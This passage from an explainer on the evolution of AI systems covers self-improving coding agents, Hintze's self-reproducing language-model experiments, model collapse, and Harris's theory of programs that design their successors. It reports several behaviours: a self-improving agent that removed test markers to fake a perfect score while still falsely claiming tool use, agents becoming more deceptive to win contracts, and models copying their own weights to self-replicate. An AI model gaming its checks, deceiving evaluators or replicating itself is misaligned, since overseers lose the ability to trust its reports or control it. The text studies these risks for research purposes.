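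One of the smaller trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. The original had 18 direct offspring, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. In general, fine-tuned models are far more likely than quantized ones to start new branches.

Laufer and colleagues then measured how similar the labels of related models were. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But on average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more similar to each other than either was to the parent.

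Sibling models on Hugging Face were more like each other than like their parent because developers tended to make the same kinds of change. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has 100 labels and each offspring randomly changes 15 of them, each offspring shares 85 labels with the parent, but two siblings share only about 72, because their changes usually fall in different places. If both siblings instead change the same 15 labels in the same way, they still share 85 with the parent but share all 100 with each other.

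These changes had clear directions:

| Trait | Typical change from parent to offspring |
|---|---|
| Licence | From licences that restrict use to more permissive ones |
| Language | From many languages to one or a few, usually English |
| Documentation | To about half the length, with more automatically generated text |
| Task | From basic processing of text or sound, through translation and text generation, towards classification |

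The licence differed between parent and offspring in 15% of about 320,000 pairs, and the task differed in 23%. One ordering of the 20 most common licences matches the direction of 84% of the changes between them. If the changes were random, no ordering would match much more than half.

Some of the new licences may break the terms of the old ones. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, though careless labelling could also explain some of the licence changes. Changes to the website affect what developers report about their models, and fine-tuning software writes some of the documentation automatically. Both may explain part of the similarity between sibling models.

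Laufer and colleagues interpret the trends as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. In the Price equation, these changes belong to the transmission term, not the selection term. English could become more common because developers turn multilingual models into English ones, even if English models leave no more offspring than others. Researchers would need to compare how many offspring each kind of model leaves to find out whether selection adds to this trend.

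The labels also do not directly measure a model's weights or behaviour. A licence can change while the weights stay the same, and fine-tuning can alter how a model behaves without changing any label. The study therefore cannot show whether later generations perform better. Showing accumulated improvement would require testing parents and offspring on the same tasks.

Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their similarity measurements because merges do not fit into simple trees. Merging is still much rarer than the other methods. If it became common, most models on the site might belong to one connected network, and improvements from separate lineages could be combined in one model, as they were in the contests.

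### One cycle of automated breeding

In automated breeding, a language model can now make the changes to a program. A computer tests each result, and a rule decides which versions the model edits next. *Evolution through Large Models*, a project by Lehman and others, replaced the random mutations of earlier systems with a language model's edits. However, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), that system did not rewrite its own method of producing improvements.

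In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. In practice, such proofs are impossible for most changes to an AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

Their system works on coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it that gives the model instructions, lets it use tools and runs the code it writes. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each cycle then has five steps:

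1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A higher score improves an agent's chance, but the chance falls as the agent has more offspring that can still edit code.
2. The parent examines the records of its own tests and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system gives the new agent ten programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
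5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The last step works like purifying selection, because an agent that can't edit code can't produce offspring. The step doesn't require an agent to be better than its parent, though, so the archive also keeps agents with low scores.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. The share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where agents have to change existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, where they mostly write solutions from scratch in several programming languages. Later agents could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

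The Polyglot result also shows why a new test is useful after selection. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the run, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent's score hardly changed, from 14.0% to 14.2%. Some decline is normal after selection, because the best score among many agents is often partly due to luck.

The full system did better than two versions that each lacked one feature. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents couldn't use their own improvements to produce offspring. Scores rose early on, but progress soon slowed. The second version had no archive and always changed the latest working agent, so one bad change made all later improvements harder.

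The archive helps lineages cross the kind of fitness valley that caused trouble in Avida. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. If agents had competed directly for space, rivals might have eliminated these two before their descendants improved. The archive never removes a working agent, so a lineage can get worse for a while and still continue. It also makes the system less likely than the MathWorks contestants to concentrate on one leading solution.

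### What stays fixed

Only the agent's own code can change in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model's weights, the benchmark, the archive and the rule for picking parents stay the same. During each SWE-bench run, for example, every agent used the same version of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This resembles the bacteria that confine most mutations to a few places, except that people chose which parts could vary.

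Because the code and the model are separate, Zhang and colleagues could put other models into the same agents:

| Language model | Tasks solved on SWE-bench by the first agent | Tasks solved by the best later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The improved code helped all three models, so the improvements weren't just tailored to one of them. But the benefit ranged from 10 to more than 40 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced these three, and the results can't show how much the same code would help a current one.

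The improvements also partly carried over to other tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the first agent, even though the system had never tested it there. The best agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%.

The scheme depends on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself. This is plausible, since changing an agent's code is a programming task, but an agent that is good at fixing other software may still judge poorly what to change next in its own code. A benchmark is also a form of external selection, and programs in earlier experiments often met the selection criterion without serving its purpose. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated selection could make undesirable behaviour worse if the benchmark doesn't measure it. They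 ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored the agents' changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

### Newer systems in 2026

Later systems have changed some of the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides selection by estimating the potential of an agent's whole lineage, or clade, instead of relying on the agent's own score.

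Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 45%, while agent B solves 40% but its descendants average 55%. A rule based on individual scores would favour A. A rule based on descendants' scores would favour B, and it selects for evolvability more directly. The difference could matter because a good score does not guarantee good descendants. In LaBar, Hintze and Adami's experiments, the class of programs that became the fastest copiers was worse at gaining new functions. The disadvantage of the second rule is that the system has to produce and test some descendants before it can judge their ancestor this way.

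Another 2026 system, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for changing agents editable too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this approach has improved performance in several fields. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a better coding agent makes better changes but still follows the same sequence of steps. A system that can edit this sequence might find a better one. It might also damage the sequence, which would affect every later change, much as a faulty factory in Kowald's model of space probes builds a worse factory. Software has an advantage over the probes because an exact copy of an earlier version can replace a damaged one, if something outside the damaged procedure can recognize the fault.

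## Language models that reproduce themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the code around a language model but did not change the model's weights. Hintze asked whether a language model can itself evolve, which requires offspring that inherit its differences and can reproduce in turn. He is the manuscript's only author, but Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the starting genomes and the code for the experiments and ran them. Hintze prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results. He plans to publish the code once a journal accepts the manuscript, so other researchers can't yet repeat the experiments exactly.

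He compares several ways in which a model could reproduce, including these four:

| Method | What offspring inherit | Source of mutations | Main cost of one offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights | None | Copying a file |
| Training from a genome | A text | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model |
| Mutating the weights | The weights | Random changes during copying | Copying a file |
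| Teaching | A text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Days of training |

### Copying the weight file

A language model normally can't read its own weights, but a model that controls a computer can copy the file that contains them and start the copy. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a study in which success rates for self-replication rose sharply within a year and passed 80% for some models in some scenarios. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might spread without human help by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. However, the models that managed the whole process did so only in simplified tests.

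Exact copying can make a model common, but selection cannot act among the copies because they do not differ. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that Anthropic suggested the worst case might be a swarm of different models. Selection could then favour some models over others, but no model would improve by copying itself. Some experts quoted in the article considered Anthropic's warning exaggerated and thought that models were too large to move efficiently.

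Some AI agents would need to copy much less to reproduce themselves. The post *personality self replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and a program that sends requests to a language model. Copying the text files is enough to copy the agent, as long as the copy can reach a language model. An agent can also edit text much more easily than weights, so copies could differ in ways that later copies inherit. The post warns that evolution could then quickly make the problem worse, but this is a prediction, not an experimental result.

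### A genome that trains its offspring

Hintze's second method never copies the weights. The genome is a short program, and a controlled environment that he calls the box puts every model through the same cycle:

1. The box runs the genome. The program builds a new neural network with random weights and trains it on a single text, which is the genome itself.
2. The box gives the trained network a fixed opening phrase, and the network writes out a genome one byte at a time.
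3. The box runs the new genome, and the cycle repeats.

The box uses the genome twice, as in von Neumann's machine. It also prevents offspring from accessing their parents' files, so they can't copy the weights as a shortcut.

Mutations come from the second step. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible byte, and the box picks one at random according to these probabilities. A network that has memorized its genome well gives almost all the probability to the right byte, but the box still occasionally picks a wrong one.

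The first genome was 1,791 bytes long. In three successive generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. If errors are independent, 43 exact copies out of 60 imply about 0.33 errors per copy, or about 2 per 10,000 bytes. But some errors came in bursts. In one offspring, four neighbouring characters in a file name were wrong, so the estimate is closer to the rate at which bursts begin than to the rate of wrong characters.

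All the other offspring died. The one with the wrong file name, for example, saved its trained network where the box didn't look for it. Because none of the mutations were harmless, this lineage could stay the same or die out, but it couldn't improve. To check whether mutations could be inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. One working offspring had a misspelled word in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

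Hintze also tested which other language models could write such a genome from a description of the box. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven models with 14 to 32 billion weights that anyone can download. None of the 18 models he ran on local computers succeeded. Most models had only one conversation of up to five rounds, so a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Of the four flagship models that didn't produce a working genome, one never replied. Another, Claude Opus 5.5 itself, failed because its provider's content filter blocked the direct request.

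Two of the successful genomes made copying errors rarer by multiplying the network's scores before the box turned them into probabilities. The box gives each byte a probability proportional to e^z, where z is its score. If the right byte scores 14 points more than each of the 256 alternatives, the chance of a wrong pick is about 256 × e^(−14), or 2 in 10,000. Doubling all the scores widens the gap to 28 points and lowers the chance to about 2 in 10 billion. At that rate, about one in three million copies of a 1,791-byte genome would contain an error. Hintze argues that a model that reproduces by sampling cannot avoid errors, but multiplying the scores could make them so rare that the method would hardly differ from exact copying.

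### How selection improved copying

The first genome copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze built an ancestor that copied itself poorly. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its training settings, such as the size of the network, depend on 48 short lines of arithmetic, which he calls genes. The genes are in comments, and the program skips any that it can't read, so a mutation in a gene can change the settings without breaking the program.

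Hintze then let 100 of these models compete. Each received the same computing budget, B, and used part of it, C, for its own training. Every offspring used a further fixed amount, R, so the number of offspring was:

**k = (B − C) / R, rounded down**

B was 40 trillion arithmetic operations and R was 1 trillion. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. On average, 1.3 of these would be exact copies. The box pooled the offspring of all the models and drew the next 100 at random, whether they worked or not. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 could reproduce.

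Two mutations then spread through the population. Each deleted the line break between two genes, which made both unreadable:

| Model | Training (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the network slightly wider. Training then took more computation, so the model with this mutation had three fewer offspring than the ancestor, but it made six times as many exact copies. The second mutation raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. This made copying more accurate and reduced the computation it required. By generation 16, the average copying fidelity was 92%. All 88 models that could still reproduce carried both mutations.

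An earlier population died out because Hintze had selected for speed alone. He chose parents in inverse proportion to the amount of training they needed, so a model that needed half as much was twice as likely to be chosen. One mutant had ruined genes and barely trained its network. A mutant that needs one ten-thousandth as much training as each of the others will take about 99 of every 100 places as a parent, and this one took 99 in generation 17. But its network hadn't learned the genome, so none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

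Selection for speed had rewarded the parent before anyone knew whether its offspring could reproduce. The fixed budget removes the advantage of skipping training, because doing so would raise the number of offspring from 24 to at most 40, and none of them would work.

### A controller that improved while other parts drifted

Hintze next added content to the replicators beyond their copying code. Following whole populations for hundreds of generations would have been too expensive, so he followed three lineages. At each step, he tested several offspring and continued with the best one, even if it was worse than its parent.

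In two of the lineages, he selected for accurate and cheap copying:

**F = A² / C**

Here A is the share of offspring that work. Squaring A makes F proportional to the number of working grandchildren per unit of computing, because both the offspring and the grandchild must work.

One of these genomes contained a 2,141-byte version of a short story by Ambrose Bierce, which the program never used. Within 300 steps, the story had lost its title and parts of words, and two deletions had shortened it to 1,282 bytes. Selection contributed to the deletions because a shorter genome takes less computation to copy, as in Avida. The computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold. During this decline, the network lost its attention layer, the part that relates each byte to the ones before it. It could still copy its genome by storing which byte belonged in which position, but it had lost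 much of what makes a language model useful, because selection for copying alone did not favor keeping it.

The second genome contained 100 facts written as questions and answers, and its training code taught the network to answer them. The answers did not affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed, mostly in the questions. One question now began "Sporo played at Wimbledon". The lineage still answered 84 of the original questions correctly.

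In the third lineage, selection acted on how well a simulated agent caught narrow blocks falling towards it and avoided wide ones. The agent's four sensors had a blind spot between them, so it could not distinguish narrow blocks from wide ones with a single reading and needed to store earlier readings. A 64-letter controller in the genome set the agent's response to every combination of sensor readings and memory. Random controllers handled about 47% of the 80 test cases correctly, and the best possible controller without memory handled 77.5%.

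A network that had memorized the controller would rarely change it, so the genome trained the network on copies of itself in which about one in 16 controller letters was random. The network learned to write the rest of the genome reliably, but not these letters. Offspring differed from their parents in about 4 of the 64 controller letters, while an average of 16 out of 20 offspring had no changes anywhere else. This implies that the controller letters mutated roughly 900 times as often per byte as the rest of the genome. Contingency loci in bacteria also mutate far more often than the rest of the genome.

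The lineage passed 77.5% at step 8 and had a perfect controller at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. In 30 comparison runs, scores rose about as fast when an ordinary program mutated the controllers at random. The language model therefore provided a way to copy the genome, but it was no better than random mutation at finding useful changes.

Hintze selected this lineage only for its controller, and its copying machinery also drifted. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for each copy. At step 97, another left the code that randomized the controller unable to produce three of the 12 letters. The lineage still solved the task ten steps later, but a harder task might have needed the missing letters.

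### When the weights are the genome

Training a new network for every offspring takes a lot of computation, so Hintze tried a replicator whose offspring inherit their parent's weights and skip training. The network writes a program that copies the network's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as a child. The child then uses its own weights to write its own program. An error the parent makes in writing its program can affect how the program builds the child, but the child inherits only the weights.

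The program also contained a controller for the block-catching task. A model's fitness was 1.2^c, where c was the number of test cases its controller handled correctly, so one more success meant 20% more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. About 90% of the models could reproduce at the start, and their controllers handled half of the cases correctly. The results at the end were:

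| Weights changed per copy, on average | Models able to reproduce | Cases handled correctly, on average | Best population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Most populations had died out | 57% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 0.03 | 75% | 57% | 68% |

At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. Copying code made up 70% of each program, so most mutations that changed the program damaged its ability to reproduce. Harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them, which led to mutational meltdown. Every generation still had 100 places, but fewer and fewer models could reproduce. Populations with lower mutation rates usually survived, but their controllers improved a little and then stalled.

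Another 12 populations at the highest rate stopped mutating. In each, nearly all working models had come to write two characters that turned the mutation instruction into a comment, so their programs skipped it and copied the weights exactly.

Selection favors exact copying here for the reason behind the reduction principle. An exact copier loses no offspring to mutation, so it leaves more working offspring than a mutating rival with an equally good controller. A rival that handled one more case correctly would have 20% more offspring, which could outweigh that advantage, but such improvements had become rare, while the exact copier benefited in every generation.

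Hintze ended a run when no child had differed from its parent for 20 generations, so he did not test whether the programs would have stayed unchanged permanently. An error in writing the program could in principle restore the mutation instruction, but programs carrying it would again lose children to mutation.

He also tried to prevent freezing by barring exact copies from reproducing. All 80 populations under this rule died out. At the lowest mutation rate, about 97% of children would have been exact copies, so the rule left very few that could reproduce. At high rates, more children differed from their parents, but harmful mutations accumulated sooner.

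The earlier lineage had solved the same task because it could change its controller while leaving its copying code almost untouched. Random changes to the weights could affect both. Hintze leaves open whether a better design could separate them.

### Teaching a child model

All these models were tiny and stored little besides their own genomes. To test reproduction in a general language model, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. A genome can't hold that much text, so a child model has to learn from its parent.

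Hintze trained the parent to write out a 14,258-byte genome, because a model of this size couldn't compose one itself. When the genome runs, it has the parent generate a large collection of text and trains a new network, the child, on it. The child learns to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. It also trains on the genome at regular intervals.

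The child learned the genome much sooner than it learned what its parent knew. After 2 billion tokens, 13 of 16 new genomes that it wrote worked, and 11 were exact. On seven standard tests, however, it recovered only 36% of its parent's margin over chance. If guessing gave 25% on a test and the parent scored 65%, a child with this recovery would score about 39%. Other measures showed similar losses:

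| Measure | Parent | Child after 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks that passed | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium programming tasks that passed | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard programming tasks that passed | 34% | 0% |

Hintze took the facts that the parent answered correctly and ranked them by the parent's confidence. The child got half of the top third right, but only a quarter of the rest.

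More training would help, but the data don't show how much. A curve that levels off at about 41% recovery fits them as well as a straight line, which has no limit. Training the child on 2 billion tokens took about three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that 10 billion tokens would give a child about two thirds of its parent's knowledge, but training a population of 100 such children on one card would take about four and a half years.

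The experiment also didn't produce a lasting lineage. A child trained on 800 million tokens wrote a genome that trained a grandchild, but the genome's settings gave the grandchild only 100 million tokens of training, and none of the grandchild's offspring worked. Even if later generations could reproduce, each might perform worse than the one before. If each kept 36% of its parent's margin over chance, a grandchild would have 13% of the original margin and a great-grandchild 5%.

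### How repeated teaching loses rare knowledge

Model collapse is the progressive decline of models that train on other models' output. Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events in the original data disappear and the model's behaviour becomes narrower.

Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose one in 1,000 of a parent's texts mentions a fact, and the child trains on 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the texts the child sees mentions it. If some do, chance may still make the fact rarer in the child's own texts, and the next generation may miss it. Once every mention has disappeared, later models can't recover the fact from their parents, just as a population under Muller's ratchet can't recover its best genome. Errors in learning can add a steady bias, as they do in chains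 of human learners.

Later work found that the outcome depends on whether real data remain available. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but reports that adding real data in every generation can reduce it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping the original data alongside the new synthetic data could avoid collapse. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persisted even when real and synthetic data were mixed. In their analysis, as little as 0.1% synthetic data could stop a model from improving.

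These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use the word "collapse" for different things. Some mean a decline that continues until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of real data. A model can meet the second definition while remaining useful and no worse than its parent. Keeping real data in the training set could therefore prevent a continuing decline without making synthetic data as good as real data.

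Hintze's experiment can't distinguish the effects of collapse from those of insufficient training. The child trained on about 15,000 times fewer tokens than its parent, so it would have known less even if people had written all the text. Training a second child on the same amount of human writing would show how much difference the model-generated text made. Hintze also assumes that a self-reproducing lineage receives no new real data. That was true in his experiment, but a model with internet access could collect human writing for its offspring. However, a growing share of the text online comes from AI.

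### Scale, design and realism

The smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model Hintze used for teaching. No model in his experiments both wrote its own genome and passed on general knowledge. Cheaper hardware and better training methods could narrow or close this gap.

The successful replicators also needed careful design. Hintze's genes let mutations change the training settings without breaking the program, and the controller lineage began with code that directed mutations to the right place. For the experiments with inherited weights, he chose settings under which the ancestor copied itself reliably, but those populations still didn't adapt for long. The experiments show that language models can evolve from a designed ancestor, but not how likely such an ancestor is to arise by accident.

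The box supplied processors, ran the programs and picked the bytes, and nobody tried to stop the replicators. Outside it, a replicator would have to get and keep computing power. Hintze thinks that a tiny replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is already feasible. He may be right, but his controller improved because partial success earned a higher score at each stage. An attack on a security weakness might earn no reward until it fully succeeded, and in Avida the hardest operation never evolved when researchers rewarded only the final result.

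Hintze also proposes a method that he did not test. A model could copy its weights exactly and then train the copy further on a collection of texts that the model had inherited and changed. The copy would not need to be trained from scratch, and new variation would come from the texts instead of random changes to the weights. Offspring could then inherit what their parents had learned.

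## Evolution when the parent designs its offspring

Most theory about evolving programs concerns random copying errors. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent program instead chooses a change and writes it into its offspring's code.

A designed change can be large and still work. If copying gets one symbol in 10,000 wrong, a particular set of 20 changes will appear together in fewer than one copy in 10^80. Random mutation can normally reach such a combination only if the intermediate programs also survive. A parent that understands its own code can make all 20 changes in one edit. But if it misunderstands what makes a good program, all its offspring may be worse in the same way.

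Later mutations can reverse earlier ones, so a population under random mutation can keep returning to the same genomes and reach a balance between mutation and selection. The reduction principle relies on this balance. When parents design their offspring, the series of designs may never return to an earlier one, in which case there is no balance to reach.

### A tree of possible programs

In April 2026, Harris proposed a model for this situation. It arranges all possible programs in a tree that branches from one starting program. Each program has a set of possible successors and a probability of proposing each one. People allocate computing power to the programs, and the amount a program receives determines its fitness, meaning the number of successors it produces.

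Suppose 100 copies of a program are running, and the program has a fitness of 3 and proposes successor B 20% of the time. The next generation then contains 300 successors, 60 of which are B. The parents do not carry over, so a program can persist only by proposing a copy of itself.

Harris measures a program's long-term success by its lineage exponent, the rate at which the number of its descendants grows per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the number of descendants after s generations, the exponent is:

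**g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases**

If average fitness in a lineage alternates between 1 and 4, the lineage quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2, the geometric mean of the two values, rather than their ordinary average of 2.5. Harris uses an upper and a lower exponent for lineages that never settle at one rate, for example because each period of fast or slow growth is long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

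A descendant can be much fitter than its ancestor, but it can't have a higher exponent, because its lineage is part of its ancestor's and can't grow faster in the long run. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 1 and proposes B only once in 1,000 times, but B's descendants triple in every generation. A starts with only a thousandth of a copy of B on average, but tripling makes up for that in less than seven generations. B's descendants are also A's descendants, so A's exponent must be at least 3 too.

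In one of Harris's examples, every program is equally likely to produce a fitter successor or a less fit one, and the size of the change halves with each generation:

| Steps from the starting program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Up | 1.5 | 2 |
| Down | 0.5 | 1 |
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 1 |
| Down, down | 0.25 | 0.5 |

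The "up, down" program is fitter than the starting program, but its descendants can never reach a fitness of 1.5. The fittest descendants of "up, up" approach a fitness of 2, so the "up, down" lineage's share of the population shrinks towards zero. Only programs that keep the starting program's exponent can have descendants that last.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a related measure, estimating an agent's potential from its descendants' results. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a system by Lai and colleagues that also records how uncertain each estimate is. The system draws a random value from each agent's likely range and picks the agent with the highest value, which gives agents with few descendants a chance of being picked. Such measures are only a rough guide to the lineage exponent, which depends on growth in the indefinite future.

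### Why fitness can fall, and two ways to prevent it

The basic model does not guarantee that average fitness rises. If a program with a fitness of 3 proposes only a successor with a fitness of 2, and that successor proposes only one with a fitness of 1, the average falls from 3 to 1. The programs within each generation are identical, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and the transmission term is negative.

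Harris considers two conditions that limit this decline. The weaker one, preservation, requires every program to have at least probability h of producing an offspring at least as fit as itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself as its own successor.

If a program has a fitness of 3 and h is 0.5, it has three offspring, and on average at least 1.5 of them are as fit as their parent. Each of these in turn has, on average, at least 1.5 such offspring. In the long run, the lineage therefore grows by a factor of at least 1.5 (h times the program's fitness) per generation.

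Average fitness can still rise and fall under this guarantee. In one of Harris's examples, rescaled to a top fitness of 3, programs in a main line put half of their offspring into the line's next generation. The other half have a fitness of 0 or 1.5, alternating by generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.5 pass it on to half of their offspring, and the rest get 0. Average fitness eventually alternates between 1.2 and 1.875. The population grows 2.25-fold every two generations, exactly the guaranteed minimum, but average fitness never approaches 3.

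The stronger condition is locking. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies of itself. Under this condition, every program has a probability of at least h of producing a locked copy. The two conditions guarantee very different numbers of descendants for a program with a fitness of 3 when h is 0.5:

| Generation | Minimum under preservation | Minimum under locking |
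|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 121.5 |
| 10 | 58 | 29,525 |

Half of the offspring may be useless in every generation under preservation, but this loss happens only once with locking, because the locked copies then triple each generation.

Harris proves that with locking, average fitness converges to the highest value in the tree, as long as that value is finite. Suppose the highest value is 3 and h is still 0.5. Eventually, a program with a fitness above 2.9 appears, and its locked copies grow more than 2.9-fold per generation. Programs with a fitness of 2.9 or less multiply more slowly. At least half of the offspring of unlocked programs above 2.9 are locked copies, so their other offspring can multiply at most 1.5-fold. The locked copies with a fitness above 2.9 therefore take over the population. The same argument works for 2.99 or any other value below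 3.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and it assumes an infinitely divisible population. If an unlocked program finds nothing better, the unlocked share of its lineage halves every generation, to about one in 1,000 after ten generations. In Harris's model, even a tiny share can continue the search. Among 1,000 real programs, the last one able to design something new could disappear by chance, and fitness would then stay at the level it had reached. A smaller h would keep more programs searching for longer. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every agent in their archive some chance of becoming a parent again.

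If fitness has no upper limit, locking no longer keeps weak programs rare. A new program may be so fit that its offspring vastly outnumber all older locked copies. If 50% of those offspring are locked, 1% are even fitter, and 49% have a fitness of zero, then almost half of the next generation will be useless. This can happen again in every generation while average fitness rises without limit.

### When fitness and human benefit differ

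High fitness means only that a program gets a lot of computing power. To measure the effect on people, Harris adds up the benefit from all running programs and considers the average benefit expected from a program of a given fitness. If this expected benefit changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, the total converges to the benefit expected at the highest reachable fitness.

That value may not be the best one. Suppose that programs with fitness 0, 1, 2 and 3 bring an average benefit of 0, 3, 4 and 3. Fitness and benefit are positively correlated, but selection moves the population past the most useful programs, which have a fitness of 2, to those with a fitness of 3.

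The result also fails if losses can be unlimited. Even when nearly all programs are close to the highest fitness, a few dangerous ones can dominate the expected outcome. If their share of the population halves every generation but the harm each could do triples, the expected loss grows by 50% each time. Harris gives the extreme case of a single program with zero fitness that causes an infinite loss.

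Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two parts vary independently, and deceptiveness doesn't affect how well a program designs capable successors. If locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, both parts converge to their highest values. For example, if capability can contribute up to 2 and deception up to 1, only a program with the maximum of both has a fitness of 3. Locked copies of an equally capable but honest program have a fitness of 2. If the two start in equal numbers, the deceptive copies outnumber the honest ones by about 58 to 1 after ten generations.

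The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. If deception used up resources that a program needed for its real work, the program might not be able to reach both maximums. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut their computing power, deception would lower fitness. The model shows what follows if deception raises fitness, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

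In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a situation where deception might help an agent win. Two AI agents competed for a contract in each of 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had a private description of what it could really offer. A language model acting as the client chose the winner from the agents' public statements alone, and an auditor that could see the private descriptions counted deceptive claims. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

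The researchers tested six models without telling them whether they could deceive. After the rewrite, the models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of their turns that contained a deceptive claim rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. Strategies that agents had developed when told to deceive also transferred better to new scenarios than those developed when told to be honest.

This is weak evidence about evolution, because there was only one revision and no population of competing strategies. The agents already made false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions before the revision, so better persuasion could explain much of the rise in wins. Even agents told to prioritize honesty made deceptive claims in about 40% of their turns. One of these agents, Gemini, won every contract, but the experiment could not show how a fully honest agent would have done. The results support the narrower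 point that agents can become more deceptive when a judge sees only their claims.

### Would objective tests solve the problem?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on automatic tests instead of human judgment. Programs could still score well without being useful, but selection would no longer specifically favour programs that deceive human evaluators.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. The test detected such claims with markers in the agent's log. The agent removed the markers and got a perfect score, but the underlying problem remained. No person judged its answers, but anyone who relied on the score would still have been misled.

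Hiding the test makes deliberate cheating harder. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², a system that keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. Selection can still produce programs that cheat a hidden test if the test stays the same, because a variant can pass by luck and then multiply. The Avida programs that stopped copying during Ofria's speed test had no knowledge of it. Evaluators would also have to change the tests and check how the programs perform in real use, which often requires human judgment. Objective criteria are most useful where the test measures nearly everything people care about.

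### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao use their own model to compare the speed of three kinds of adaptation. Each individual chooses one of two actions, and the environment determines which action succeeds in that generation. Those who choose correctly have offspring, and the rest have none. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. A lineage in which everyone made the same choice would die out the first time that choice failed.

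If a share f choose the first action instead, the lineage loses some growth in every generation. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret:

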